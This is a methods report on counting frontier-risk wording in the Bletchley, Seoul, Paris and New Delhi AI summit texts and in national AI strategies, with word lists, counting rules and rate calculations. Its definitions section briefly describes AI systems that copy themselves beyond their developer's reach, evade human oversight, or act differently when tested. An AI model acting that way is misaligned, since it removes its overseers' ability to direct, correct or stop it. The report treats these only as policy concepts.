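# Measuring frontier-risk language in AI summit declarations and national AI strategies, 2023 to 2026

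## The four summits and the claim to be tested

Between November 2023 and February 2026, governments held four international summits on artificial intelligence (AI): at Bletchley Park in England, in Seoul, in Paris and in New Delhi. Each produced at least one joint statement by participating governments. In the Bletchley statement, they recognised a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models. The New Delhi statement does not contain the words "risk" or "safety". Several commentators have concluded that governments are retreating from AI safety. Anyone can check that conclusion against the summit statements, which are short and public, and against the AI strategies that many of the same governments publish.

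| Place | Dates | Official name | Joint texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | Bletchley Declaration |
| Seoul | 21–22 May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Seoul Declaration, with a Statement of Intent on AI safety science as its annex; Seoul Ministerial Statement |
| Paris | 10–11 February 2025 | AI Action Summit | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI |
| New Delhi | 16–21 February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact |

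Britain convened the first summit as a closed event about the risks of advanced AI. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union backed its main result, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records a side statement that a smaller group of governments and ten AI companies agreed to on the second day.

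South Korea and Britain co-hosted the Seoul summit. Leaders met virtually on the first day and, as China Daily reported, ministers met in person on the second. The leaders signed a short declaration and its annex. A larger group of ministers signed a longer statement, which has the most detailed passages on dangerous AI of any of the summit texts. The Australian government's page *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) includes all three documents.

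The agenda grew for the Paris summit. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) lists five topics: AI for public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety was not a separate topic. The summit's statement, available in full from the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), follows this wider agenda. India widened the agenda again. According to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), the New Delhi summit admitted 300,000 people and resembled a trade show more than a policy conference. The declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), has seven themes, including skills, energy and access to computing. A wider agenda leaves less room for each subject, which alone would reduce the references to catastrophic harm but not eliminate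 them.

None of these texts is legally binding, so no government took on a legal duty to regulate a company or test a model. The Council of the European Union treated the Paris statement as a "non-binding instrument", and did the same for the New Delhi text in its *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026). The Bletchley and Seoul signatories used similar language, such as "resolve", "affirm" and "encourage", often qualified by "as appropriate".

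### Terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was frontier AI in November 2023 but no longer is in 2026. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, unlike one that only plays chess or sorts images. This definition comes from the Bletchley Declaration, which refers to models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Some later definitions are wider. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) includes specialised models, software agents that carry out tasks with little supervision, and robots built on frontier models.

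Catastrophic risk is the possibility of harm on a very large scale. The standard example is a biological weapon, developed with a model's help, that kills great numbers of people. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that governments commissioned at Bletchley, reports that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025. The companies' own tests could not rule out that those models would help novices develop such weapons.

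Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. An example would be a model that copies itself to outside computers and keeps running after its developer has shut down the original. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) presents two influential definitions. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Bengio and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The self-copying model would meet the EU's definition at once, but it would meet the stricter one only if nobody could see how to recover the copies. Governments have mostly used neither phrase. They wrote of "issues of control" at Bletchley and of models that might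 "evade human oversight" at Seoul.

Safety testing, or evaluation, means examining a model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour before or after release. One method is the uplift study, in which researchers compare how well people do a task with the model and with, for instance, only an internet connection. Another is red-teaming, in which a team looks for weaknesses and ways to misuse the model. Bengio and colleagues add that reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish a test from real use.

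These ideas overlap. The World Internet Conference puts loss of control inside its category of catastrophic and existential risks, together with deception and self-replication. The single label "frontier-risk language" covers wording in an official text that refers to catastrophic harm, loss of control or safety testing of frontier AI. It is much narrower than language about AI risk in general, and excludes passages about biased hiring software, lost jobs or the electricity demand of data centres.

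A national AI strategy is an official document that sets out a government's aims and measures for AI, such as the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025. An AI safety institute is a public or government-backed body that does research on AI safety, tests models or writes guidance. Britain launched the first one around the time of the Bletchley summit. The government told Parliament that it would build public capacity for testing and research. The United States, Japan, Canada and others followed with institutes or plans for them.

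### The claim

The clearest early statement of the retreat is *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025), an essay in the legal and security outlet Lawfare by Jakub Kraus, a journalist who had worked at an AI policy group. Kraus begins by noting that the word "safety" does not appear in the Statement on AI for Prosperity, which the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, issued in June 2025. Kraus contrasts this with the code of conduct that the G7 had produced less than two years earlier through the Hiroshima AI Process, its series of talks on generative AI.

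The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* (2023) dates from 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. It lists eleven voluntary actions for developers of the most advanced systems. Under the first, developers should test their systems before release, partly through independent outsiders. They should consider risks including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, models that copy themselves or train other models, and chain reactions that could harm an entire city. By contrast, in the statement of the G7 (2025), leaders committed themselves to faster adoption of AI in public services, help for small businesses, energy for data centres and partnerships with developing countries.

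Kraus's count of zero is correct, even when the annex is included. "Safe" occurs once, in the title of an earlier G7 plan, and "risks" occurs once, in a phrase about developing countries' worries over "disruption and exclusion". The 2023 code's "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI" became "secure, responsible, and trustworthy AI" in the 2025 statement. The leaders still promised to build on the Hiroshima process and to raise awareness of the scheme under which companies report on their compliance with the code.

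The comparison also mixes two kinds of document. The code is technical guidance for AI developers and the 2025 text is a leaders' statement about adoption, so some of the difference between them comes from the type of document rather than the passage of time. It is fairer to compare the 2025 text with the G7 (2023) leaders' statement that welcomed the code, in which leaders recognised "the need to manage risks". The contrast is still there, but it is much weaker.

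The result also depends on how far back the comparison goes. Kraus found that G7 documents mostly stressed AI's benefits before ChatGPT, became more cautious in 2023, and then returned to enthusiasm. But the G7 Research Group, which tracks the promises leaders make at these summits, classed 21 of the 24 AI commitments it found at the 2018 summit in Charlevoix, Canada, as dealing with risks. Eight of the 24 promoted gender equality, so at least five must fall into both groups, and "risk" here plainly includes social harms far from anything a frontier model might do. For 2025 the group counted 47 commitments and, like Kraus, saw a shift away from risks. The two accounts differ on 2018 because they don't share a rule for what counts as a risk.

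Kraus then looks beyond the G7. NATO's revised AI strategy of 2024 had a section on misuse, while its 2025 adoption plan stressed the need to "win the technology adoption race". Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability, Britain kept delaying its AI bill, and the US Congress considered a ban on most state AI laws. Kraus considers the Trump administration the main cause, followed by competition with China, industry lobbying and AI's commercial success. He also lists counter-examples, including 18 new Californian laws and joint testing by several safety institutes, but judges them "increasingly the exception rather than the norm" without giving a count to support this.

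The New Delhi summit took place six months after Kraus's essay. Writing about it in 2026 for CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis, Anda Bologa makes a more compact version of the argument. Bologa observes that the Bletchley conclusions repeat "risk" and "safety" and that the Delhi declaration uses neither word. Bologa argues that governments that once saw AI as a hazard to contain now see it as an economic asset to win, and that Delhi completes a gradual shift that began at Seoul.

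One sentence in the Delhi text supports Bologa's reading better than the word count does. At Bletchley, governments affirmed that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" was "especially urgent". In New Delhi they noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". The wording is similar, but "risks" has become "security aspects" and "especially urgent" has become "important". The word "gradual" fits less well. In the Seoul Ministerial Statement, governments wrote about chemical and biological weapons and about models that evade oversight in more detail than they had at Bletchley, so any decline started after Seoul.

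Other observers of the Delhi summit agree on what the declaration says but interpret it differently. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), notes that the declaration omits frontier AI altogether. It also finds the promises companies made in New Delhi much weaker than those they made in Seoul, where they agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below set limits. Brookings accepts that diffusion has replaced safety as the summits' organising theme, but sees safety "persisting as an implementation challenge for testing and standards".

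### Three questions

Much of this disagreement arises because the claim that governments moved away from frontier-risk language after 2023 combines three questions, and different parts of Kraus's evidence address different ones. The G7, Paris and NATO documents are evidence of whether joint texts changed. The new names of the British and American institutes are choices by individual governments. Withdrawing a directive or delaying a bill is a policy decision, regardless of the language used to describe it.

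The easiest question to settle is whether the joint texts changed, since that requires only the texts and a rule for counting. Counting Bologa's two words, "risk" and "safety", is a start, but both are broad. A declaration could drop both words and still provide for tests of dangerous models, or repeat both in a passage about consumer products.

Determining whether individual governments changed requires documents that each of them wrote alone. A joint text contains what all its signatories would accept, and the signatories differ from summit to summit. The United States and Britain declined to sign in Paris. A joint text can also differ widely from what the host government's own officials write. The declaration from India's summit has no frontier-risk language, but in a foreword to the report by Bengio and colleagues, published the same month, India's minister for electronics and information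 technology, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote that "safety and security remain critical priorities" and commended model evaluations and thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

Policy change is measured by laws, budgets, institutions and tests, which can weaken while the wording on risk gets stronger, or the reverse. France, Germany and Italy signed the Bletchley Declaration, but Kraus recounts that in late 2023 the same three governments opposed binding rules on general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act and argued for voluntary self-regulation. The US institute no longer has "safety" in its name, but Brookings reports that it still convenes the international network of its counterparts.

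## Choosing which documents to compare

A word count of the summit texts depends on which texts are included. Bletchley and Seoul each produced several documents, written by different people for different purposes, while Paris and New Delhi each produced one main declaration. Comparing all the Bletchley documents with the New Delhi declaration alone will make safety language seem to collapse, partly because of how the documents were grouped.

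| Summit | Document | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU |
| Bletchley Park | Chair's Summary | The British government alone |
| Bletchley Park | Safety Testing statement | Britain as chair, recording what leaders of ten countries, the EU and ten companies agreed |
| Seoul | Seoul Declaration and annex | Leaders of ten countries and the EU |
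| Seoul | Seoul Ministerial Statement | Ministers of 27 countries and the EU |
| Seoul | Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 16 companies at first, others later |
| Paris | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI | Participating governments, without the United States and Britain |
| New Delhi | New Delhi Declaration | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agency |
| New Delhi | Frontier AI Impact Commitments | AI companies |

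The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) is the document most likely to distort a count. It is more than twice as long as the Bletchley Declaration, and no other government signed it. It also includes ideas that participants only suggested, such as requiring developers to prove a model safe before releasing it, or "an infallible off-switch" for AI in critical infrastructure. It uses the phrase "loss of control" twice, where the declaration has only "issues of control". Including the summary in a count would therefore attribute Britain's wording to 28 countries.

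The company commitments are a different kind of text. AGORA's database entry *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the Seoul commitments, in which firms promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit and to say what level of risk they would find intolerable. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes the New Delhi counterpart as voluntary agreements that the Indian government announced and leading companies endorsed. The first is titled "Advancing Understanding of Real-World AI Usage", according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. Researchers can reasonably compare the Seoul and New Delhi commitments with each other, but neither is evidence of how governments write.

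### A frequency table and what went into it

Sunil Abraham's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), a reference page about the New Delhi summit, has a table of word frequencies for all four summits. These are some of its rows:

| Words | Bletchley | Seoul | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, safe | 82 | 38 | 6 | 0 |
| Risk, risks | 57 | 26 | 1 | 0 |
| Frontier models | 44 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
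| Security | 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Open* | 8 | 7 | 4 | 0 |

Abraham's commentary treats the first column as a description of the Bletchley Declaration and credits the declaration with "an overwhelming focus on safety, risk, and frontier models". The declaration is far too short to contain that many uses of these words. In a hand count excluding the title, "risk" or "risks" occurs 18 times, "safe" or "safety" 15 times, and "frontier" eight times, compared with 44 for "frontier" in the table.

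The two other Bletchley documents seem to explain the difference. "Risk" occurs 18 times in the declaration, 34 times in the Chair's Summary and five times in the Safety Testing statement. The total is 57, exactly Abraham's figure. "Safe" and "safety" occur 75 times in the three texts, or 80 times counting the titles and two uses of "safely". That is close to Abraham's 82, and footnotes could account for the other two. The table doesn't list the documents behind each column, so this is an inference, but the counts fit three documents far better than one.

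An exact match can still mislead, as the Seoul column shows. Two sets of documents each contain "risk" exactly 26 times: the leaders' declaration with the Ministerial Statement, and the leaders' declaration with its annex and the company commitments. The counts for "safety" don't distinguish the two sets either; only the less prominent rows of the table do.

| Words | Abraham's Seoul figure | Declaration, annex and company commitments | Declaration and Ministerial Statement |
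|---|---|---|---|
| Risk, risks | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| Safety, safe | 38 | 34 (38 with titles and "safely") | 38 (40 with titles) |
| Harm, harms | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Right, rights | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Security | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The set with the company commitments fits every row, and Abraham lists it among the outcomes of the Seoul summit. His list does not include the Ministerial Statement. That statement is easy to miss because the UK government published it on its own page, as *Seoul Ministerial Statement for advancing AI safety, innovation and inclusivity* (2024), while the leaders' declaration and its annex appear together in *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024).

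If this reconstruction is right, Britain alone wrote 34 of the 57 "risks" in the Bletchley column, and 21 of the 26 in the Seoul column come from promises by companies. The table also omits the one Seoul text in which ministers discussed chemical weapons and models that evade human oversight. The Paris and New Delhi columns appear to contain one joint declaration each. The fall from 57 to 0 is therefore measured between three documents, the longest written by the host, and a single negotiated text.

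The zeros for "safety" and "risk" at New Delhi are correct, but the zero for "open" is not. The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), a copy of the official text, recommends "Open-source AI applications", and an asterisk after a search term normally means that any ending counts. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration (New Delhi, 18-19 February 2026)* (2026), the draft that delegations received nine days before the summit adopted the text, contains the same phrase, so working from an earlier version wouldn't explain the error. The search more likely skipped hyphenated or capitalized words. The mistake is small, but it matters because the table's New Delhi column is almost all zeros and Abraham's own commentary praises the declaration for its "explicit embrace of open AI resources".

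The first column, Bletchley, also includes the host's own account, while the last, New Delhi, leaves out the host's own words. Vaishnaw, India's electronics minister, told the New Delhi summit that "we must also find collective solutions for mitigating risks", and in the next sentence spoke of "placing human safety and dignity at the heart of AI", Global Government Forum reports. A like-for-like count would include these two sentences, though they would hardly bring New Delhi's emphasis on risk up to Bletchley's.

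### Which summit texts belong together

Signatures are a better guide than titles to which documents are comparable, because the two called "declaration" came from groups of very different sizes. The EU and the leaders of ten countries signed the Seoul Declaration. The same ten countries took part in the Safety Testing session at Bletchley, and the Seoul annex cites that session's outcome. The Ministerial Statement had the widest support at Seoul, and 25 of its 27 countries had also backed the Bletchley Declaration.

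The choice between these pairings decides whether the word "risk" became rarer or more common between the first two summits:

| Texts compared | "Risk" at Bletchley | "Risk" at Seoul |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration and Seoul Declaration | 18 | 4 |
| Bletchley Declaration and Seoul Ministerial Statement | 18 | 22 |
| Safety Testing statement and Seoul Declaration with annex | 5 | 5 |
| Abraham's columns | 57 | 26 |

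These are raw counts from texts of different lengths, so they can't measure how strong a change was. But they show that someone could accurately report a steep fall, a modest rise or no change, depending on the documents compared. The later decline, from Seoul to Paris, is less sensitive to the choice of documents, which changes its size a good deal but not its direction. Abraham calculates that safety references dropped by 84.2 per cent. If Abraham's count of six for Paris is right, the drop is 77 per cent from the Ministerial Statement and 50 per cent from the leaders' declaration alone. The result for "catastrophic" is even less sensitive, since the word occurs once in the three Bletchley documents, in the declaration, and in none of the Seoul texts, including the companies' text.

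The most defensible choice for a series covering all four summits is the text backed by the widest group of governments at each one: the Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul Ministerial Statement, the Paris statement and the New Delhi Declaration. Paris and New Delhi produced no separate leaders' text comparable to the Seoul Declaration. The Seoul leaders' documents can serve as a check, with their figures printed alongside. The series excludes the Chair's Summary and the company commitments.

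One weakness of this series is that the summits' agenda widened. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) traces the first step to Seoul, where AI's opportunities were added. Comparing only the passages about safety partly corrects for this. In the Ministerial Statement, 14 of the 22 uses of "risk" fall under the heading "Safety". The nearest equivalent at New Delhi, the passage headed "Secure and Trusted AI", doesn't use the word, so the New Delhi text still has less risk language under the narrower comparison.

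The other weakness is that governments can move a subject from a declaration to a supporting paper. The New Delhi Declaration recognises a "Trusted AI Commons", a shared collection of technical tools and benchmarks, and a voluntary guidance note. A working group on safe and trusted AI, which India chaired with Brazil and Japan, also prepared an outcome document. Neither the note nor the outcome document has the standing of the declaration, and adding them would repeat the error of the Bletchley column. But the zeros for New Delhi apply only to the declaration.

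After choosing which documents to compare, researchers must also choose which version of each to use. The AGORA copy of the Seoul company commitments, collected in September 2024, names 16 firms, while Abraham's page gives the number as 20. The numbers differ because officials added signatories up to February 2025, as the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows. The embassy's copy of the New Delhi Declaration lists 89 countries and organisations, whereas New India Samachar (2026), an Indian government magazine, gives 91. Additions like these change who agreed to the text but not its wording.

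Copying errors can badly distort word counts. On the Australian government's page, many instances of "AI" in the Seoul Declaration are typed with a lowercase L instead of a capital I. The two letters look identical on most screens, but a search for "AI safety" in that copy finds only one of the declaration's seven uses of the phrase. Anyone who repeats a count needs the exact file, with its source and date, and should clean the text before searching it.

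### Pairing national documents

A national AI strategy comes from a single government, so changing signatories are not a problem. But strategies are hard to compare because governments publish on their own schedules and call many kinds of document a strategy. To detect a change, a researcher needs a document pair, which is an earlier and a later document of the same kind from the same government. In this report, the earlier document dates from between January 2023 and mid-2024, and the later one is the government's most recent from 2025 or 2026.

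The early window covers the months around the Bletchley and Seoul summits, when attention to catastrophic risk was high. That suits the claim under test, but it also biases the result toward a decline, because a series that starts at its peak is almost certain to fall. If a government has a strategy from before 2023, it is worth including as a third point, since it could show whether a later drop is a retreat or a return to the government's usual way of writing.

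"Same government" has to mean the same level of government. Scotland has its own AI strategy, which can't be used in place of Britain's. "Same kind" rules out comparing a strategy with a minister's speech, or a white paper with a statute. The same mismatch weakened Kraus's comparison of a G7 code with a leaders' statement.

*How countries write their AI futures*, an LSE Business Review article by Antoine and Chalmers, maps 56 countries by the themes in their latest strategies. Antoine and Chalmers write that a country's position depends partly on "which document is treated as representative", and the United States is an example. Its AI Action Plan of 2025 put it in a group of growth-oriented strategies, but they add that the government's legislative recommendations of March 2026, a shorter and more targeted text, would place it elsewhere. The same administration issued both official documents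 less than a year apart.

CEPA's *How — and who — should govern AI?* describes another candidate, an executive order by President Trump that is mostly voluntary but opens the way to more government review of AI models. A researcher who took that order as the latest American document might well find more about testing than in the Action Plan. It is also the closest match in kind for the Biden administration's October 2023 executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. A researcher can still compare the 2023 order with the Action Plan, but must state the difference in document type next to the result. Because choosing the most recent document is not enough on its own, the researcher should also fix the type of document before reading the candidates and check whether the newer text replaces the older one or supplements it.

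Many countries will have no pair of earlier and later strategies to compare. Strategies are spreading fastest among countries that had no formal AI policy five years ago, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). A government that published its first strategy in 2025 has no earlier wording to retreat from. If such countries are included in the average for 2025 and 2026 but not in the one for 2023, the average may fall even though no government changed its wording. They belong in a separate list, marked as missing rather than unchanged. The remaining pairs will over-represent governments that took up AI policy early, so the result won't represent all countries.

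Elections complicate comparisons between the pairs that do exist. The web pages for the Chair's Summary and the Safety Testing statement both carry a notice that the Conservative government of 2022 to 2024 published them. Labour took office in July 2024, so any British pair under this rule is likely to span the election, just as an American pair spans the change from Biden to Trump. The wording in such a pair may differ because voters replaced the people who were worried, even if nobody became less worried. A table of pairs should name the government in office at each date, and two texts from one administration, where they exist, make a useful control.

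Translation affects the words that matter most. French *sécurité* and Chinese *anquan* can each mean either safety or security, so a translator has to choose. A move from "safety" to "security" looks like a change of policy in an English text but may not be visible in the original. Two translators working two years apart can also choose different English words for the same term, which makes it look as if the policy changed when it didn't. Countries also understand the two concepts differently, and the Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank, recommends that those working together on AI safety address these differences.

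Official translations help, but they are not word-for-word. The English title of the Paris text calls it a "statement" on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, while the French version, the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), is a declaration and puts sustainability first. For national strategies, it is safest to count both documents in a pair in the original language, with a word list made for that language. Failing that, both should come from the government's own English editions or from the same translator, and a reader of the original should check every passage where the result depends on the word "safety" or "security".

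## Building the word list and counting

The word list needs several terms for each idea, because governments can express the same idea in different words. The Bletchley Declaration uses "catastrophic" once and "control" twice, both times in the phrase "issues of control". The Seoul Ministerial Statement uses neither word, but it refers to "severe risks" and to models that might "evade human oversight". Counting only "catastrophic" for catastrophic risk and "control" for loss of control would wrongly suggest that governments dropped both ideas within seven months.

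Researchers call a set of search terms a dictionary, and political scientists have long known how dictionaries fail. In *Text as Data*, a widely used guide to the automatic analysis of political texts, Grimmer and Stewart (2013) argued that every quantitative model of language is wrong but some are useful, that computers extend careful reading without replacing it, that no one method suits every task, and that researchers have to validate each new application. They also warned that a dictionary works only where the words have the meaning its makers intended. For example, researchers had measured the tone of company reports with a general list of negative words that included "cancer" and "tax", so a health-care firm describing its ordinary business could score as negative. Counting the word "safety" in AI policy documents causes the same problem.

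### The word list

In the list below, an asterisk stands for any ending, so "catastroph*" finds both "catastrophe" and "catastrophic".

| Concept | Usually a match | A match only if the passage is about advanced AI models | Not a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | catastroph*; existential risk* or threat*; human extinction; mass casualt*; weapon* within five words of biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological | severe risk*; severe harm*; large-scale harm* | natural disasters; nuclear power |
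| Loss of control | loss of control; lose or losing control; issues of control; uncontrollab*; misalign*; self-replicat*; autonomous replication; evad*, escap* or undermin* within five words of oversight | human oversight; control; alignment; deception | export controls; quality control; alignment of laws or standards |
| Safety testing | safety test*; red-team*; model evaluation*; external evaluation* | evaluat*; test*; threshold*; benchmark* | evaluation of spending programmes; vehicle test sites; medical tests |
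| General words, reported separately | safe, safer, safely, safety, unsafe; risk, risks, risky, risk-based | none | safeguard*; social safety nets; safety at work |

A word list taken only from the Bletchley Declaration would almost certainly show a decline, because later texts would score lower just for using different phrases. Some terms therefore have to come from outside the texts being compared. The G7's code of conduct of October 2023, for example, refers to models that copy themselves. The researcher should fix the list before counting. If a useful term turns up later, the researcher should add it and recount every text.

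The rule about weapons shows why searching for exact phrases is risky. In the Seoul Ministerial Statement, a search for "chemical weapons" finds only the name of the Chemical Weapons Convention. It misses the more relevant passage, where ministers say that a model might help non-state actors obtain "chemical or biological weapons". A search that allows a few words between "chemical" and "weapons" finds it.

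"Severe risks" is harder to classify because "severe" is weaker than "catastrophic" and, in a strategy about hospitals or banks, could describe almost anything. In the Ministerial Statement, however, ministers illustrated it with weapons of mass destruction and with models that copy themselves without permission, so there it belongs under catastrophic risk. The phrase occurs six times, and a search for it misses two more sentences about risks that "would be severe" without precautions. If the published count lists these eight uses separately, readers who disagree with the classification can subtract them.

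Context also determines whether "human oversight" counts as a match. The phrase occurs three times in the same statement. The first is in a general list of principles, next to privacy and data protection, and does not count. The other two are in the paragraph about models that might evade oversight, and both count. "Appropriate human oversight" in the Bletchley Declaration is also excluded because it appears in a similar general list.

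It is unclear whether anything in the New Delhi declaration counts as frontier-risk language. Brookings treats the declaration's phrase "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" as evidence that safety still played a part there. That is a reasonable reading of safety in general, but the phrase isn't frontier-risk language, because it could equally describe a bank's fraud detector. The nearest equivalent at Seoul was "safe, secure and trustworthy", which occurs five times in the Ministerial Statement. The New Delhi version keeps "secure" and "trustworthy" but replaces "safe" with "robust". A word count records this only as a lost match for "safe", so a reader has to compare the two phrases to notice the substitution.

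### Rules for matches

Each search result must then satisfy a few rules. The Australian government copy of the Ministerial Statement is a good test of them because it uses "safe" and "safety" in many different ways.

| What the count includes | Matches |
|---|---|
| Every word beginning with "safe" | 30 |
| The same, without the section heading "Safety" | 29 |
| Without "safeguard", "safeguards" and "safeguarding" | 25 |
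| Without the names of summits and reports | 22 |
| Without passages on other kinds of safety | 19 |

The last step removes three uses that concern benefits of AI or conditions at work. Ministers hoped that AI would strengthen "social safety nets", protect people from disasters and accidents, and reduce the burden on employees "while protecting rights and safety". The sentence about disasters also contains "risks", so it produces a false match for "risk" too. Altogether, 11 of the 30 results are not plain statements about the safety of AI.

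Matching words by their stem is convenient but catches too much. The stem "safeguard", for example, matches "safeguarding intellectual property rights". Removing every form of "safeguard" also drops the other three uses, which concern protections on frontier models, including the possibility that a model gets around them. The list for loss of control still picks up the passage about that possibility, but only because it includes "autonomous replication" and the phrase about oversight.

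The count should include headings in both the matches and the word total, or in neither. Leaving them out is better for these texts because a heading repeats the subject of the passage below it. Hyphenated words stay in, so "risk-based" counts as a use of "risk" and as one word of text.

The rule for counting proper names is the one most likely to change a result. Any text that mentions the "AI Safety Summit" adds a match for "safety", whatever the writer thinks about the subject. A later text that refers back to the AI Action Summit in Paris loses that match, even if what governments say about danger hasn't changed. But governments choose the names of their summits and institutes, so a new name can be significant in itself. The solution is to publish the count with and without names, and to treat a renaming as separate evidence.

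The four summit texts contain no negated risk terms, but national documents will. If a government wrote that it saw no evidence of catastrophic risk, the sentence would belong in a separate column, because the main count would treat it as a warning.

A phrase can match two lists. For example, "safety testing" counts as both a testing term and a use of "safety". The overlap is harmless unless someone adds the counts for the general words to those for the three specific concepts. "Security" needs a separate column because one version of the retreat claim is that "security" has replaced "safety".

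### From counts to rates

A long text has more room for any word, so a comparison needs to allow for length:

rate per 1,000 words = (number of matches ÷ number of words) × 1,000

The UK government page with the Bletchley Declaration has 1,135 words of body text, excluding the title, the list of countries and the notes. "Safe" and "safety" occur 15 times, a rate of 13.2 per 1,000 words (15 ÷ 1,135 × 1,000). The Seoul Declaration uses them 12 times, a fifth fewer, but it has only 682 words, so its rate is a third higher, at 17.6.

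| | Bletchley Declaration | Seoul Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Words of body text | 1,135 | 682 |
| "Safe" and "safety" | 15 | 12 |
| Rate per 1,000 words | 13.2 | 17.6 |
| The same words, without names and titles | 14 | 8 |
| Rate per 1,000 words | 12.3 | 11.7 |

The rise disappears when names and titles are excluded. Four of the 12 Seoul uses are in the names of the Bletchley summit, the companies' commitments and the annex, and in the title of a United Nations resolution. Only one use in the Bletchley text is excluded, a reference to future "AI Safety Summits". The remaining gap between 12.3 and 11.7 is too small to be meaningful, since one more match in the Seoul text would raise its rate by 1.5.

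The word totals also depend on whether the list of countries is counted. The Bletchley list is at the end, outside the body, while the Seoul list takes up 26 words of the opening sentence. Removing those words would raise the second Seoul rate to 12.2, almost the same as Bletchley's.

The rate also doesn't show that five of the eight remaining uses in the Seoul text are versions of the summit's slogan ("safety, innovation and inclusivity" three times and "safe, innovative and inclusive" twice). Leaders who repeat the slogan do put safety among their priorities, so these are proper matches for the general word, but the slogan doesn't refer to dangerous models. This is the main reason to rely on the specific lists when the question is about frontier risk.

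Published word counts for these texts vary, so anyone quoting a rate should state what the total includes. SiliconANGLE's *28 countries sign Bletchley Declaration on AI safety* (2023) put the declaration at about 1,300 words. That total would lower the Bletchley rate from 13.2 to 11.5, a larger difference than the one between the two summits after removing names. For Paris, Parmy Olson's column *Paris summit's AI pinky promises aren't enough* gives the final statement as 799 words and a separate count gives 793, a difference too small to affect any rate.

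### What a zero means

The New Delhi Declaration contains neither "catastrophic" nor "safety". One absence is much stronger evidence than the other, because the words were not equally common to begin with.

A simple way to see this is the Poisson model, a standard description of how often a rare event occurs when it has the same small chance at every point. Here the event is a particular word, and the points are the positions in a text. If a writer uses a word at a steady average rate, the chance that a text contains none is

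P(0) = e^(−λ)

where e is about 2.718 and λ is the number of uses one would expect in a text of that length. The Embassy of India in Belgrade copy of the New Delhi Declaration has 891 words of body text. "Catastrophic" occurs once in Bletchley's 1,135 words, so at the same rate New Delhi would have 891 ÷ 1,135, or 0.79 uses. The chance of none is e^(−0.79), about 46 per cent. A group of governments exactly as worried as those at Bletchley would omit the word almost half the time.

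For "safe" and "safety" the expected number is 11.8, and the chance of none is about 1 in 130,000.

That second figure is exaggerated, because it treats Bletchley's rate as exactly known when it comes from one short document. A more cautious calculation takes the 15 uses in the two texts and finds the probability that all of them would fall by chance in Bletchley, which has 56 per cent of the combined words. That probability is 0.56 to the power of 15, or roughly 1 in 6,000. For the single use of "catastrophic", it is 56 per cent. The cautious calculation makes the first result much less extreme but does not change the conclusion.

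Grouping terms helps when individual words are rare. On the three specific lists, Bletchley has eight matches: one for catastrophic harm, two for issues of control, one for alignment with human intent, two for safety testing and two for evaluation. At that rate, a text of New Delhi's length would have 6.3 matches on average, and the chance of it having none is about 1 in 530. The absence of all three concepts is therefore informative, even though the absence of "catastrophic" alone is not. A single missing word is more informative in a longer text, but at Bletchley's rate a text would need about 3,400 words for the chance of missing "catastrophic" to fall to 5 per cent. Many national strategies are longer than that, while the main summit declarations are all much shorter.

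The same reasoning applies to the leaders' texts. At Bletchley's rate, the Seoul Declaration would contain nine uses of "safe" or "safety". It has 12, but the model gives 12 or more about one time in five, so the apparent rise was weak evidence of a real change even before the names were excluded from the count.

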